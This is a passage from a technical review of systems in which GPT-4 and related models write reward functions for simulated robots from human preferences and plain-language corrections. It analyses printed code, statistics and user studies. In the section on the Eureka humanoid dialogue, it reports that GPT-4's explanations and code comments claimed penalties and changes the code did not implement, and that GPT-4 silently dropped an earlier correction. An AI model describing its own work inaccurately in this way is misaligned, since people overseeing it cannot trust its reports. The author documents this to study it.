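1. chooses mutation or crossover, with equal probability;
2. picks a group at random, favouring groups with a high average rating;
3. picks one parent from the group for mutation or two for crossover, favouring high ratings;
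4. gives GPT-4 Turbo the parents' code, ratings, component values and human feedback, and asks for a new reward function;
5. trains a policy with the result and has people judge it;
6. adds the new reward function to its parents' group if its rating is at least the group's average.

From time to time, reward functions also move between groups. At the end, the system returns the policy with the highest rating.

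In ordinary genetic programming, mutation and crossover change programs at random. Here GPT-4 Turbo makes the changes and gives reasons for them. For a mutation, it selects one component of the parent, explains the planned change and rewrites the component. For a crossover, it combines the components that seem to work best in each parent. It might take the speed term from a car that holds its speed well and the steering term from one that turns smoothly. On the driving task, the two operations together did better than crossover alone, which did better than mutation alone, though Hazra and colleagues were limited to two random seeds.

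The survival rule is less strict than Eureka's, which keeps one winner per round. Adding a reward function that matches a group's average can't lower that average, so Hazra and colleagues conclude that the average never falls. That holds only at the moment of admission, because the system updates all the ratings after each generation. With 16 reward functions spread at random over 13 groups, many groups also start with one member or none, too few for crossover, which needs two parents from the same group.

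Evaluators don't write their remarks. The system inserts the boxes they ticked into a text template. In one example for the car, the text listed collision avoidance, lane keeping, consistent speed and the handling of turns as positive, and smooth steering as negative. GPT-4 Turbo then changed only the steering term. Let s be the standard deviation of the last four steering actions. Leaving out a scaling constant, the term went from e^(−s/0.1) to e^(−(s/0.1)²). The aim was to tolerate small corrections and punish erratic steering more:

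| Steering variation s | Old term | New term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The numbers fit the explanation, but GPT-4 Turbo's other claim, that the new term would give the learning algorithm a sharper signal, is only partly true. A car that improves from 0.30 to 0.20 gained about 0.09 points per step under the old term and gains 0.02 under the new one. The new term gives a stronger signal for a car that already steers fairly well, but a weaker one for a car that steers wildly.

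The ticked boxes directed GPT-4 Turbo to the right term, which a choice alone could not have done. But they cover only the aspects the designers anticipated. An evaluator who notices that the steering is jerky only when another car approaches cannot report that. The ratings also lose information, because they combine all the evaluators' preferences into one score per car. If half the evaluators prefer a brisk car and half a cautious one, both cars' ratings will stay near 1500, and both reward functions will look mediocre to GPT-4 Turbo even though each suits half the evaluators.

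### Ranking gaits instead of code

Clark and colleagues use rankings differently, because they want a robot to adapt while the user waits. A round of REvolve on the driving task takes about 50 hours of training on 16 high-end graphics processors, whereas Clark and colleagues do all the training beforehand. They train one policy for a small four-legged robot that takes five extra numbers as input: the desired speed, the desired pitch (how far the body tips forwards or backwards), and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. The same five numbers set the targets in the reward function, so choosing them selects a reward function for which a policy is already trained.

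The user describes a behaviour, such as "happy". GPT-4 proposes several candidates, using a prompt that contains examples of number lists with descriptions. The robot performs each candidate, and the user ranks them. The team's live study used four candidates, so ranking them implies six pairwise comparisons.

The system uses the user's ranking to calculate a new list of five numbers, rather than just to select one of GPT-4's proposals. It adjusts the numbers with gradient descent until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the ranking as well as possible. Suppose the four gaits differ only in pitch, at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the ideal pitch. If a user ranks them 20, 10, 30, 0 from best to worst, the ideal is a pitch that none of the four gaits had. It must be above 15 degrees because 20 beat 10, and below 20 degrees because 10 beat 30.

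Six comparisons provide little data for fitting even five numbers, so Clark and colleagues assume that a user who prefers one gait to another also prefers any short segment of the first to any short segment of the second. This turns six comparisons into thousands of training examples but adds no new opinions from the user. The assumption can fail if the user ranked a gait low because of a single stumble.

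GPT-4 only generates the starting candidates and never receives the ranking, so this design does not use human preferences for in-context learning. The fitting step is closer to standard RLHF, but it fits five numbers instead of a neural network's weights. This makes it fast, but limits the user to behavior that the five numbers can describe. For example, the system cannot learn from rankings that a gait looks happy because of how high the robot lifts its feet.

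## What recorded dialogues show about corrections in plain words

Ma and colleagues published the most detailed public record of textual correction, a complete dialogue in which GPT-4 wrote five reward functions for a running humanoid, with four remarks from a person in between. This dialogue is enough to prove that a correction can work, and readers can use the printed code to work out how corrections go wrong. But we can't estimate a success rate from a single example, which may have been the team's best.

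### Four remarks about a running humanoid

The aim was a natural running gait, which has no task score. A person's remarks replaced the reward reflection, and GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, so the dialogue needed only five training runs. The team kept the remarks as colloquial as possible so that writing them would require no expertise.

| Round | Main changes to the reward function | Resulting behaviour | What the person asked for |
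|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward speed, minus costs for energy and for joints at their limits | Squat jumps | Running |
| 2 | New terms for alternating legs, feet on the ground and an upright torso | A "duck walk": alternating legs, very low torso | Upright running |
| 3 | Double weight on the upright torso, a penalty for a low torso, a reward for height | Hopping on one foot | Upright running |
| 4 | New terms for equal use of the legs and against fast rotation; low-torso penalty and height reward gone | Not described | The low-torso penalty back |
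| 5 | Low-torso penalty restored | Upright running | |

Each of the first three remarks describes a fault in the video. After each of the first two, the next video no longer had that fault but had a new one. The "upright" term in round 2 explains the duck walk. It measures how closely the torso points straight up but not how high it is, so a robot that squats with a straight back gets full marks. The person saw the low torso, and GPT-4 added two terms that measure height.

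Hopping is harder to explain. A robot hopping on one foot can keep its torso high and vertical, so the posture terms did not rule it out. But since round 2 the code had contained a line with the comment "Penalize for jumping (both feet off the ground)". A hopping robot has both feet in the air for part of every hop, so this line should have reduced its reward.

### Comments that don't match the code

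The line had no such effect because it reads the wrong numbers. GPT-4's code picks its inputs by position from the list of 108 numbers that describes the robot's state. Ma and colleagues print the simulator code that builds this list, and with 21 joints the positions work out as follows:

| Positions | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Height of the torso |
| 1–3 | Velocity |
| 4–6 | Speed of rotation, rescaled |
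| 7–11 | Direction and tilt (10 is the upright measure) |
| 12–32 | Joint positions |
| 33–53 | Joint speeds |
| 54–74 | Joint forces |
| 75–86 | Force sensors |
| 87–107 | Actions |

The penalty for jumping counts how many of the numbers at positions 54 and 55 equal zero. These numbers are the forces at the first two joints, whereas contact with the ground would show up in the force sensors, which start at position 75. A joint force is almost never exactly zero while a robot is running, so the penalty was almost certainly zero throughout training. The line also wrongly adds up the count over all the robots that the simulator runs in parallel, so any penalty would have been the same for a robot in mid-air and one with both feet on the ground.

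The term for alternating legs has a different problem. It rewards a robot more for holding a still split than for alternating its legs. The term is the absolute difference between the positions of two joints, at indices 12 and 13 in the list. The simulator scales joint positions so that the ends of a joint's range are −1 and 1. A robot that holds one joint at −1 and the other at 1 earns 2 points per step, while a robot that swings both joints smoothly back and forth in opposite directions earns 1.27 on average.

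The printed code does not name the two joints, so it isn't clear that they are in the legs. Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a humanoid from another simulator, MuJoCo, and that humanoid's first three joint angles all belong to the abdomen. If the order is similar here, the term rewarded a bent or twisted waist.

In round 4, after the complaint about hopping, GPT-4 added a penalty "for not using both legs equally". With a and b for the same two joint positions, the penalty is |a + b − 1|, which has little to do with equality. The table combines it with the older reward for a difference:

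| a | b | Reward for difference | New penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A pair of joint positions earns at most 1, and only when one joint is at the end of its range and the other is at its midpoint or on the far side of it. Two joints at the midpoint of their range lose a point. This is nearly the opposite of what the person wanted, which was to correct hopping on one foot.

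Yet the robot eventually ran upright, and its legs alternated in round 2. The remarks may have worked through other terms in the reward functions. In round 4, for example, GPT-4 also added a rule against fast torso rotation, which nobody had asked for, to discourage "spinning or hopping". The changes may also have been due to chance, since each reward function had only one training run. Separating these explanations would require training several policies with each of the five reward functions to see whether the squat jump, the duck walk and the hop recur.

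This affects how much to trust the reward writer's explanations. In every round, GPT-4 described its changes fluently and in line with the request. Anyone who read only the explanations or the code comments would have concluded that the reward function penalised jumping and rewarded alternating legs.

### Penalties that erase the rest of the reward

GPT-4 described the low-torso rule as a penalty, which suggests that it subtracts from the reward. But the code uses the torch.where command to replace the whole reward with −1 when the torso is below 1 metre, discarding any reward calculated in earlier lines.

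In round 5, an upright robot running at 5 metres per second earns 5 points for speed and 2 for posture, or 7 in total, leaving out the energy penalty and the terms for joint positions. If its torso dips to 0.99 metres, the code gives it −1 instead, a loss of 8 points, whereas a deduction of 1 would leave it with 6. The loss grows with speed, and a robot that stays low gets no credit for running faster.

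The rule on rotation works the same way, so the final reward function penalizes a low torso and a fast spin together no more than either one alone. The code for falls also overwrites the reward, but that makes more sense because a fall ends the attempt.

The hard limits were not necessarily a mistake, and may be why the final gait was upright, since no amount of speed could make up for crouching. They might also be part of why the corrected robot was slower, if a faster gait would have rocked its torso past the rotation limit. But the person had asked for upright running, and GPT-4 didn't mention in its explanation that it had turned this request into two absolute limits.

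### A correction that disappeared

The revision in round 4 dropped both height terms from round 3, but GPT-4's introduction to the new code listed only additions and increases. One of the listed increases was a larger reward for an upright torso, yet its weight stayed at 2. The comment "Increase reward for upright torso" was left over from the previous round.

The person noticed that the penalty was missing and asked for it back. Unlike the other three remarks, this last one is about the code instead of the behaviour. The person had compared two versions of a Python function, which doesn't fit well with the team's aim of feedback that needs no expertise. Someone who saw only the videos would have noticed the problem only when the duck walk returned, and would then have had to complain again and wait for another training run. The person asked only for the missing line, so the faulty terms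 for the legs and feet stayed in the code to the end.

Missing context is an unlikely explanation for the lost correction. The round 4 prompt contained the round 3 reward function, with both height terms in it. GPT-4 also seems to have had the earlier conversation, which is more of the history than Eureka's prompts normally contain. In round 5 it wrote that the restored penalty would discourage the "duck walk", a phrase that appears in neither the fourth remark nor the round 4 code. A summary of code changes like the one in ICPL would at least have recorded the deletion for the next round.

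The restoration was also incomplete. In round 3, GPT-4 had added the torso's height in metres to the reward after the low-torso rule. A robot with its torso at 0.6 metres therefore got −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and one at 0.9 metres got −0.1, so rising increased the reward even below the 1-metre threshold. In round 5 the person asked for the penalty, and GPT-4 restored only that. A robot now gets −1 at either height and gains nothing by rising until its torso passes 1 metre.

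### The user study

Ma and colleagues showed two videos in random order to 20 undergraduate and graduate students who had no part in the research and whose knowledge of reinforcement learning varied widely. One video showed the corrected humanoid from round 5, and the other showed the best runner from the ordinary Eureka search. Fifteen students preferred the corrected humanoid. The paper calls it "a bit slower", but its forward speed was 26% lower (5.58 compared with 7.53).

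The result is unlikely to be pure chance, because if the students had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. But the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such students who prefer the corrected runner is about 51% to 91%. Ma and colleagues write "by a wide margin" on their project page, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

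A bigger limitation is that all 20 students judged the same two videos. More students would have given a more precise estimate of the preference between these two runners, but no evidence about other dialogues. The comparison also favoured the corrected runner, because the other came from a search for maximum speed and nobody had asked for a natural gait. A stricter test would have compared the corrected runner with one trained on the best of five reward functions that GPT-4 wrote from an initial prompt asking for "upright running with a natural gait", with no later corrections. If that runner had done as well, the better task description would explain the result, not the corrections. Ma and colleagues report no such comparison.

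The study does support quite well the narrower claim that, for this task, the score left out something people care about, and that a few sentences in plain language were enough to recover some of it. The ordinary search had the advantages of the task score and far more training runs, yet most of the students preferred the slower robot. Ma and colleagues also describe the new gait as safer and more stable, but that is their own interpretation of the videos, since the students reported only their preference.

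### Stacking cubes and lying down

Xie and colleagues tested corrections on a task that does have a success measure. In Stack Cube, a simulated robot arm must pick up a cube, place it on another, let go and leave it at rest. They chose this task because GPT-4's first attempts did not solve it reliably. They gave two rounds of feedback on each of six reward functions, three that GPT-4 had written with a worked example in the prompt and three it had written without one.

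With the worked example, the success rate rose from zero to one and training became faster. Without it, the gain was smaller. Xie and colleagues conclude that how much feedback helps depends on the quality of the first reward function. A plausible reason is that code written with an example tends to divide a task into stages, so GPT-4 can link a remark such as "it never lets go of the cube" to one stage and fix it. If the code simply adds all its terms together, GPT-4 has to reorganise the function first. Xie and colleagues suggest having the model write the stages first and fill in the detailed terms through conversation, but they leave this for later work.

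These results are stronger evidence than a comparison of two videos because the simulator measures success and there are several starting points. But as with the Eureka dialogue, no group of reward functions went through two revisions without feedback. When a first attempt fails completely, almost any change can only help, and some of the improvement may come from letting GPT-4 try again. Three samples per group are too few to estimate how much.

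The authors gave the feedback themselves, acting as general users who looked only at the video and the learning curve, not at the code. But they knew the system well, and the learning curve showed them the success rate over time, which a person at home with a robot would not have. Whether an outsider's feedback would work as well is an open question.

In their other example, one remark was enough. The instruction was to make a four-legged robot called Ant lie down, and it lay upside down. The user wrote that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and after the next round of training the robot lay the right way up. In a separate test of six movements, the authors had counted lying down as successful in 98% of attempts. The instruction doesn't specify which side should face up, so a robot can satisfy it without doing what the user had in mind.

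This is probably the kind of correction for which plain words work best. The remark settles a question with two possible answers, and the simulator has a variable for the answer. The simulator has no such variable for "natural running", which took four remarks and a lot of luck with the code to achieve.

The time lost to a misunderstanding also varies between systems. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues used Language to Rewards and successive instructions to teach a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk. If GPT-4 misinterprets a remark in that system, the user loses a moment, whereas Eureka and Text2Reward need another training run.

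### A claim without a dialogue

*STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes similar claims for a system that uses GPT-4o mini to write rewards for a sprinting humanoid. It says that human feedback leads to "safer, higher-quality rewards" and that users can describe improvements, such as putting stability ahead of speed. But the paper doesn't quote any user's feedback or show the code before and after it. The results it presents for human feedback come from a version that starts from a human-written reward function, which is a different kind of input.

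For that version, Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 0.7 in each of three rounds. Without the human start, STRIDE had 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their run of Eureka had 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0. The paper lists two measures, the robot's best score on the task and the share of generated code that works, and it is unclear which one these figures report. The system writes ten reward functions per round and all nine figures are whole tenths, so they are probably the share of reward functions that ran without an error. If so, GPT-4o mini made fewer programming errors when it had working code to copy from, which is useful to know but has no bearing on safety.

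The prompt that Wu and colleagues print is more informative than their results. They say their method needs no task-specific prompts, but this one gives target angles for Usain Bolt's hips, knees and ankles, and a forward tilt of 20 to 25 degrees for the torso. It also includes instructions that the legs not swing inward ("no 'knock knees'") and that arms and legs move in opposite directions. These last two instructions read like corrections someone made after watching a bad run.

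If so, moving them into the task description was sensible. Eureka repeats the original instructions in every round, while a remark normally lasts for only one. A standing instruction to keep the torso above 1 metre would have repeated that requirement in round 4, when GPT-4 dropped the low-torso penalty, although GPT-4 could still have dropped it.

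## Experiments with simulated preferences and known task scores

Estimating how often feedback helps would take many recorded dialogues, so researchers often use simulated preferences, which a program computes from the task score. These cost almost nothing and are the same every time.

The main ICPL experiments would hardly have been possible without simulated preferences. Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that use up to 15,000 preference queries per run, on nine tasks with five runs each. The largest budget alone requires 15,000 × 3 × 9 × 5, or about two million, comparisons.

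Simulated preferences are an easy test, since a method that fails with perfect answers is unlikely to work with real ones. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work with people, because people sometimes can't rank two videos, or they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The program that simulates the preferences also has more information than a person, because it judges each policy by its highest score at any checkpoint during training, while a person sees only a video of the final policy.

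### ICPL against learned reward models

The nine tasks are the Isaac Gym tasks on which Ma and colleagues tested Eureka. Two are simple tasks of balancing a pole and balancing a ball. The others are a hovering quadcopter, a four-legged robot called Anymal that follows steering commands, a running Ant, a running humanoid, an arm that opens a cabinet, and two robot hands, ShadowHand and AllegroHand, that turn an object to one target orientation after another. The score is forward progress for the Ant and the humanoid, and the number of targets reached in a row for the hands. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote ICPL's reward functions.

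All three baselines train a reward model on comparisons, as in standard RLHF, and the model starts with no information about the task. PrefPPO trains its policy with PPO, as ICPL does. PEBBLE uses an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, and it recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. SURF extends PEBBLE by having the reward model label extra pairs and training it on the labels it is confident about.

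| Task | Best baseline, 49 queries | Best baseline, any budget | ICPL, 49 queries | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.99 | 9.36 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| ShadowHand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
| AllegroHand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

Every method scored 499 on the two balancing tasks. On the other seven tasks, ICPL beat every baseline at every query budget (49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000).

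Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30. They base this figure on the baselines' results with 1,500 queries, about 31 times ICPL's 49, where the baselines still performed worse than ICPL. The same reasoning applied to 15,000 queries would give a factor of about 300.

Either factor makes sense only if the baselines were held back by a lack of queries, and on some tasks they weren't. As PEBBLE's budget grew from 49 to 15,000 queries, its ShadowHand score stayed between 0.25 and 0.27. On Ant, its score fell from 9.36 at 1,500 queries to 8.54 at 15,000. ICPL scored higher with far fewer queries, but we can't say how many PEBBLE would need to match it on these tasks, or whether any number would be enough.

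The baselines may also have been weaker than in their original form. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of one or two seconds, but Yu and colleagues used whole attempts because the attempts in these tasks vary in length. A comparison of whole attempts shows which one went better but not at which moment. Yu and colleagues tried padding the attempts to equal length and cutting them into segments, but this did not work. They also left out SURF's data augmentation, one of its two main ideas, for the same reason.

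The baselines, however, received better labels. Their simulated person compared attempts using the benchmark's detailed, human-written reward, whereas ICPL's used only the task score. Yu and colleagues also tried PrefPPO with the task score and call the results similar. But the results were clearly worse on the quadcopter task, where the average distance from the target with 15,000 queries was 1.32, compared with 0.25 under the detailed reward. On the humanoid task, using the task score gave better results at three of the four query budgets, but they never exceeded 2.5.

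### The comparison with Eureka

Yu and colleagues use Eureka as an approximate upper bound for ICPL, because Eureka's prompts include the task score. To make the comparison fair, they changed Eureka to produce six working reward functions per round. ICPL scored higher on four tasks and Eureka on two, and they tied on the other three. This is not good evidence that either method is better, because ICPL's largest leads, 1.2 points on Ant and 1.7 on ShadowHand, are smaller than the standard deviations of its own results over five experiments (1.69 and 1.88).

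ICPL performed about as well as Eureka without the task score in its prompt, but the simulated person uses that score to pick the best reward function in each round, exactly as Eureka does. The comparison therefore suggests that GPT-4 doesn't need to see the score as long as something else uses it to choose correctly every time.

### The best of 150 policies

ICPL's headline score on each task is the best of 150 policies. Yu and colleagues run five experiments of five rounds each, with six policies per round, and report the highest score. Each baseline experiment trains only one policy, so a baseline's score is the best of five.

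Taking the best of more scores gives a higher result on average, even if the methods are equally good. When scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 150 is about 2.6 above it, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations.

The reported standard deviations allow a rough correction for selection. PEBBLE's best Ant score was 9.36 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the best of 150 such policies might score about 10.4. The same correction raises PEBBLE from 6.16 to about 7.6 on Humanoid, and SURF from 0.32 to only about 0.4 on ShadowHand. Selection could therefore explain about 40% of ICPL's lead on Ant and almost half of it on Humanoid, but practically none on ShadowHand. These estimates are crude because five runs measure spread poorly and the scores may not follow a bell curve.

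Part of the selection is legitimate, because ICPL works by choosing among 30 policies and its 49 queries include those choices. This doesn't necessarily take more computation either. On the humanoid task, ICPL's 30 policies took 16.4 hours to train, about the same as PEBBLE's single policy with 1,500 queries (16.6 hours). PrefPPO took 2.2 hours, so it could have trained seven policies in the time ICPL took.

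Taking the best of five experiments is harder to defend as a measure of what a user would get. A user who wanted the headline result would have to run all five, which takes 5 × 49 = 245 queries, plus four more to compare the winners. The baseline scores are also the best of five, so this step raises the scores on both sides.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues reply that they chose the metric to reflect the strongest candidate rather than an average run. They add mean scores in an appendix and report that these are still "consistently better than the baselines". This answers the objection about the best of five experiments. But the paper defines the score of one experiment as the best of its 30 policies, so the means are averages of best scores. They are a reasonable guide to what one experiment delivers when the person always recognises the best policy, but we can't tell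 from them whether GPT-4 learned anything from the preferences.

### The same search without feedback

The open-loop baseline is a better test of that. GPT-4 writes 30 reward functions from the original prompt, with no feedback between them, and each is used to train a policy. A full run of ICPL uses the same language model, trains the same number of policies and selects the best one in the same way. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison for Eureka, but with 32 reward functions instead of the 80 in a full search.

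| Task | Open loop, best (standard deviation) | ICPL, best (standard deviation) | Open loop, possible average | ICPL, possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9.35 (2.34) | 12.04 (1.69) | 4.7 to 8.3 | 8.7 to 11.3 |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 4.6 to 8.4 | 9.5 to 12.4 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 5.0 to 7.6 | 7.4 to 8.8 |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 8.1 to 20.3 | 17.6 to 23.4 |

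The last two columns follow from the others, assuming each standard deviation describes the same five scores as the maximum next to it. The average of five numbers is between 0.45 and 2 standard deviations below the largest. The gap is widest when one experiment did well and the other four did equally badly, and narrowest when four tied for best and one did badly.

On Ant and ShadowHand the ranges don't overlap, so ICPL's average was higher as well as its maximum. On Humanoid and AllegroHand they overlap, so it is uncertain which method's average was higher. ICPL's results also varied less on all four tasks, which matters to anyone who can run only one experiment. With only five experiments per method, though, even the Ant result isn't conclusive.

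In the open-loop runs, which used no feedback, GPT-4's reward functions achieved about 70% of ICPL's lead over the best baseline on Humanoid and ShadowHand, and 95% of it on AllegroHand. On Ant, they only matched the best baseline, so the whole lead came after feedback. Much of ICPL's saving in queries over learned reward models therefore comes from the information GPT-4 has before anyone has expressed a preference. Its prompt includes a description of the task and variable names such as "velocity", which a new reward model lacks.

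Yu and colleagues report that ICPL improved on the open-loop baseline by an average of 27.4% across the five tasks they later used with people. The quadcopter task improved most, by 52.4%, because its best distance from the target fell from 0.041 to 0.0195. That change of about 0.02 is small next to the open-loop results' standard deviation of 0.32. The average improvement on the other four tasks is 21%.

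### Did the reward functions improve from round to round?

If feedback works, later rounds should produce better reward functions. In an earlier version of the paper, most of the best scores on the seven harder tasks came from rounds 4 and 5. If all rounds were equally good, those two would supply 40% of them. The paper also plots the average gain over the first round, but only for Ant and ShadowHand, the tasks where ICPL improved most on the open-loop baseline. The earlier version describes this rise as "roughly monotonic", but the 2026 version claims only that scores improve after several rounds.

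Yu and colleagues print the code from one simulated search on the humanoid task, whose best scores in the five rounds were 5.80, 6.11, 7.92, 8.13 and 8.23. In the first round, the reward was

0.5 × e^(v − 5) + 0.25 × e^(−0.5 × |v − 5|) + 0.25 × e^(−0.1 × a)

where v is the forward speed and a is the sum of the squared actions. The middle term rewards a speed close to 5 metres per second, although the instruction was to run as fast as possible. This does little harm to a fast robot. At 8 metres per second, the speed term is worth about 10 points per step, and the other two can't add more than 0.25 each.

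Over the next three rounds, GPT-4 raised the weight of the speed term to 0.8 and lowered the other two to 0.1. The change hardly matters at 8 metres per second, but it does at 3 metres per second, where the speed term was worth only 0.07 in the first round and gentle actions could earn up to 0.25. By the fourth round, the speed term was worth 0.11 and gentle actions could earn up to 0.1, so a slow robot had less reason to stay gentle.

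The change was sensible and may well have helped, though each reward function had only one training run. The change is weaker evidence that GPT-4 learned from preferences, because speed was already a goal in the task description. The fifth round added a term for an upright posture. This term gives about 0.06 points more for standing straight than for lying flat, so the last small rise in the score could easily be luck.

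### Which parts of the prompt help

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see whether the scores fell. They first removed the reward traces, which are the training records of earlier winners, then the summaries of code changes, and finally the bad example. This left only the best reward function from the latest round and its training record.

| Task | Full ICPL | No traces | No traces or summaries | No traces, summaries or bad example |
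|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12.04 (1.69) | 10.50 (0.45) | 10.53 (0.39) | 11.97 (0.71) |
| ShadowHand | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.77 (2.30) | 11.63 (1.25) | 13.66 (1.83) |
| Humanoid | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.34 (0.60) | 9.42 (2.10) | 8.21 (2.88) |
| AllegroHand | 25.03 (3.72) | 25.64 (9.46) | 23.74 (8.80) | 25.39 (3.42) |
| Cabinet | 1.00 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.25) | 1.00 (0.18) | 0.51 (0.06) |

Standard deviations over five experiments are in brackets. Yu and colleagues take the lower scores without traces as evidence that the traces matter. But on Ant and ShadowHand, removing even more of the prompt brought the scores back up. The summaries and the bad example might do harm when the traces are missing. Chance is a simpler explanation, since standard deviations of 1 or 2 points are common in the table.

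The paper's summary slightly overstates these results. It says that full ICPL is among the top two versions on eight of nine tasks, but those eight include the two balancing tasks, on which every version tied. Of the seven harder tasks, full ICPL scored highest outright only on Ant and Anymal. The paper also says that the open-loop baseline performs worst, but that baseline scored lowest on only three of the seven.

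The cabinet task is the only clear case where the bad example seems to matter. Without it, none of the five searches scored above 0.51, while every other version, including the open-loop baseline, reached about 1 at least once. On this task, feedback without the bad example was therefore worse than no feedback, possibly because GPT-4 kept revising a poor early winner with nothing to contrast it with.

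If the other results hold up, asking for the worst video may often be unnecessary. Dropping that question would save four comparisons per round and reduce the total from 49 to 29. The open-loop baseline would also need 29 comparisons from a real person to find the best of its 30 policies. Without the bad example and the history, the loop still beat this baseline on Ant (11.97 to 9.35) and ShadowHand (13.66 to 9.48). It therefore seems better to spread the same number of comparisons over five rounds than to make them all at the end.

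All of these versions keep the preference. They use the task score to choose the good example, and they give GPT-4 the record of how that reward function's components changed during training. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's scores fell considerably without such records, so some of ICPL's gain probably comes from them. Labelling a random reward function as good, while keeping the training records, would show how much the choice adds.

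### Starting from a human-written reward

Ma and colleagues used known task scores to test Eureka when it started from a human-written reward in the benchmark. They chose several two-handed tasks from Dexterity that differed in how well Eureka had performed compared with the human reward functions.

On every selected task, starting Eureka's search from the human reward function produced better results than either that function or Eureka alone. This was true even where the human reward function was poor, so Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's ability to improve a reward function depends little on how good the original is.

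The improvement over the human reward function is less informative than the comparison with unaided Eureka. A search that starts from the human function and keeps whatever scores highest is likely to improve on it. Unaided Eureka is a stronger baseline because it selects reward functions the same way. If both searches ran for five rounds, it also had more attempts, since GPT-4 wrote 80 reward functions for it, compared with 64 when a human supplied the first round.

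Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. Common sense is enough to see that the position of a cup's handle matters, but choosing the form and weight of each term takes experience with reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, participants had trouble with just four numbers, which fits this view.

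Starting from a human reward function may help for other reasons. It gives the search a function that runs and has already been used to train a policy, which may keep the search from getting stuck on a bad first idea. The learning algorithm's settings also suited the human reward functions better, so a search that begins with one may benefit from those settings. A direct test would give GPT-4 only the names of the variables in the human reward function. If Ma and colleagues are right about what people contribute, those names should help almost as much as the code.

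## Trials with human participants

Yu and colleagues repeated part of their experiments with volunteers to see whether ICPL also works when people make mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the reward functions.

### Five volunteers on five tasks

Yu and colleagues recruited seven students aged 19 to 30 through posters on campus. None had experience with the tasks. Five guided searches on Isaac Gym tasks, and the other two worked on a jumping task that has no task score. Six policies had to train before every choice, so an experiment lasted two to three days even though the volunteer typed only 11 answers.

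The table gives the best score from five experiments per task, and the gain over the open-loop baseline.

| Task | Open loop | Simulated preferences | Volunteers | Gain, simulated | Gain, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (distance, lower is better) | 0.0410 | 0.0195 | 0.0183 | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 39.6% | 13.3% |
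| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.4% with volunteers and 27.4% with simulated preferences, though the five gains they list for volunteers average 18.0%. As with simulated preferences, the quadcopter task raises the average a great deal, because its distances are so close to zero that a change of 0.023 counts as a 55% gain. The volunteers did slightly better on this task than a simulated judge that never makes mistakes, which suggests that differences of this size are noise.

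On the other four tasks, the volunteers' gain averaged 8.7%, compared with 21% for simulated preferences. Their gain was about 1% on Humanoid and AllegroHand, and Yu and colleagues count only three of the five tasks as improvements.

The choice of language model complicates both comparisons. The open-loop scores in the volunteer comparison match those from the experiments with simulated preferences, which used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so Yu and colleagues apparently reused them. If so, the volunteers' gains include any difference between GPT-4o and the older GPT-4, which could have made the gains larger or smaller.

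The open-loop baseline also had an advantage, because a program picked the best of its 30 policies by task score, while the volunteers' result could only come from policies they had chosen by eye. A person choosing among videos of those 30 policies would make mistakes too, so the baseline would probably have scored lower with a human judge.

These figures are again the best of five experiments. The volunteers' average on Ant, estimated from the maximum and the standard deviation, was between 10.4 and 11.0, compared with 4.7 to 8.3 for the open-loop baseline. On ShadowHand the ranges are 8.9 to 10.3 and 4.6 to 8.4. Someone with time for only one experiment may therefore gain more on these two tasks than the table suggests, though some of the gain could be due to GPT-4o. On Humanoid and AllegroHand the ranges overlap.

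### What people can judge from a video

Yu and colleagues left out four of the nine Isaac Gym tasks. Three were so easy that GPT-4 solved them without feedback. They left out the fourth, Anymal, because people couldn't tell from a video whether the robot was following its steering commands, although a program can compute the error exactly. This was reasonable, but the volunteers' average therefore covers only tasks that people can judge by eye.

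Even on the remaining tasks, the volunteers had to judge performance by indirect signs. They couldn't measure how far an object in a robot hand was from its target orientation, but they could watch how often the target changed, because a new one appears whenever the hand reaches the old one. For the running robots, they compared how long each took to cover the same distance, which is difficult when the robots run in different directions.

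For the humanoid session in which GPT-4o's penalties had the wrong sign, Yu and colleagues also report scores that the volunteer couldn't see. These were the six policies in the first round:

| Policy | Task score | Volunteer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | Mostly spinning, ruled out |
| 1 | 2.74 | Slower |
| 2 | 4.52 | Best |
| 3 | 0.19 | Mostly spinning, ruled out |
| 4 | 2.52 | Slower |
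| 5 | 5.94 | Slower than policy 2 |

The volunteer judged speed by how soon each robot went out of view. The robots ran in slightly different directions under policies 2 and 5, and the volunteer picked policy 2 although policy 5 had scored 31% higher.

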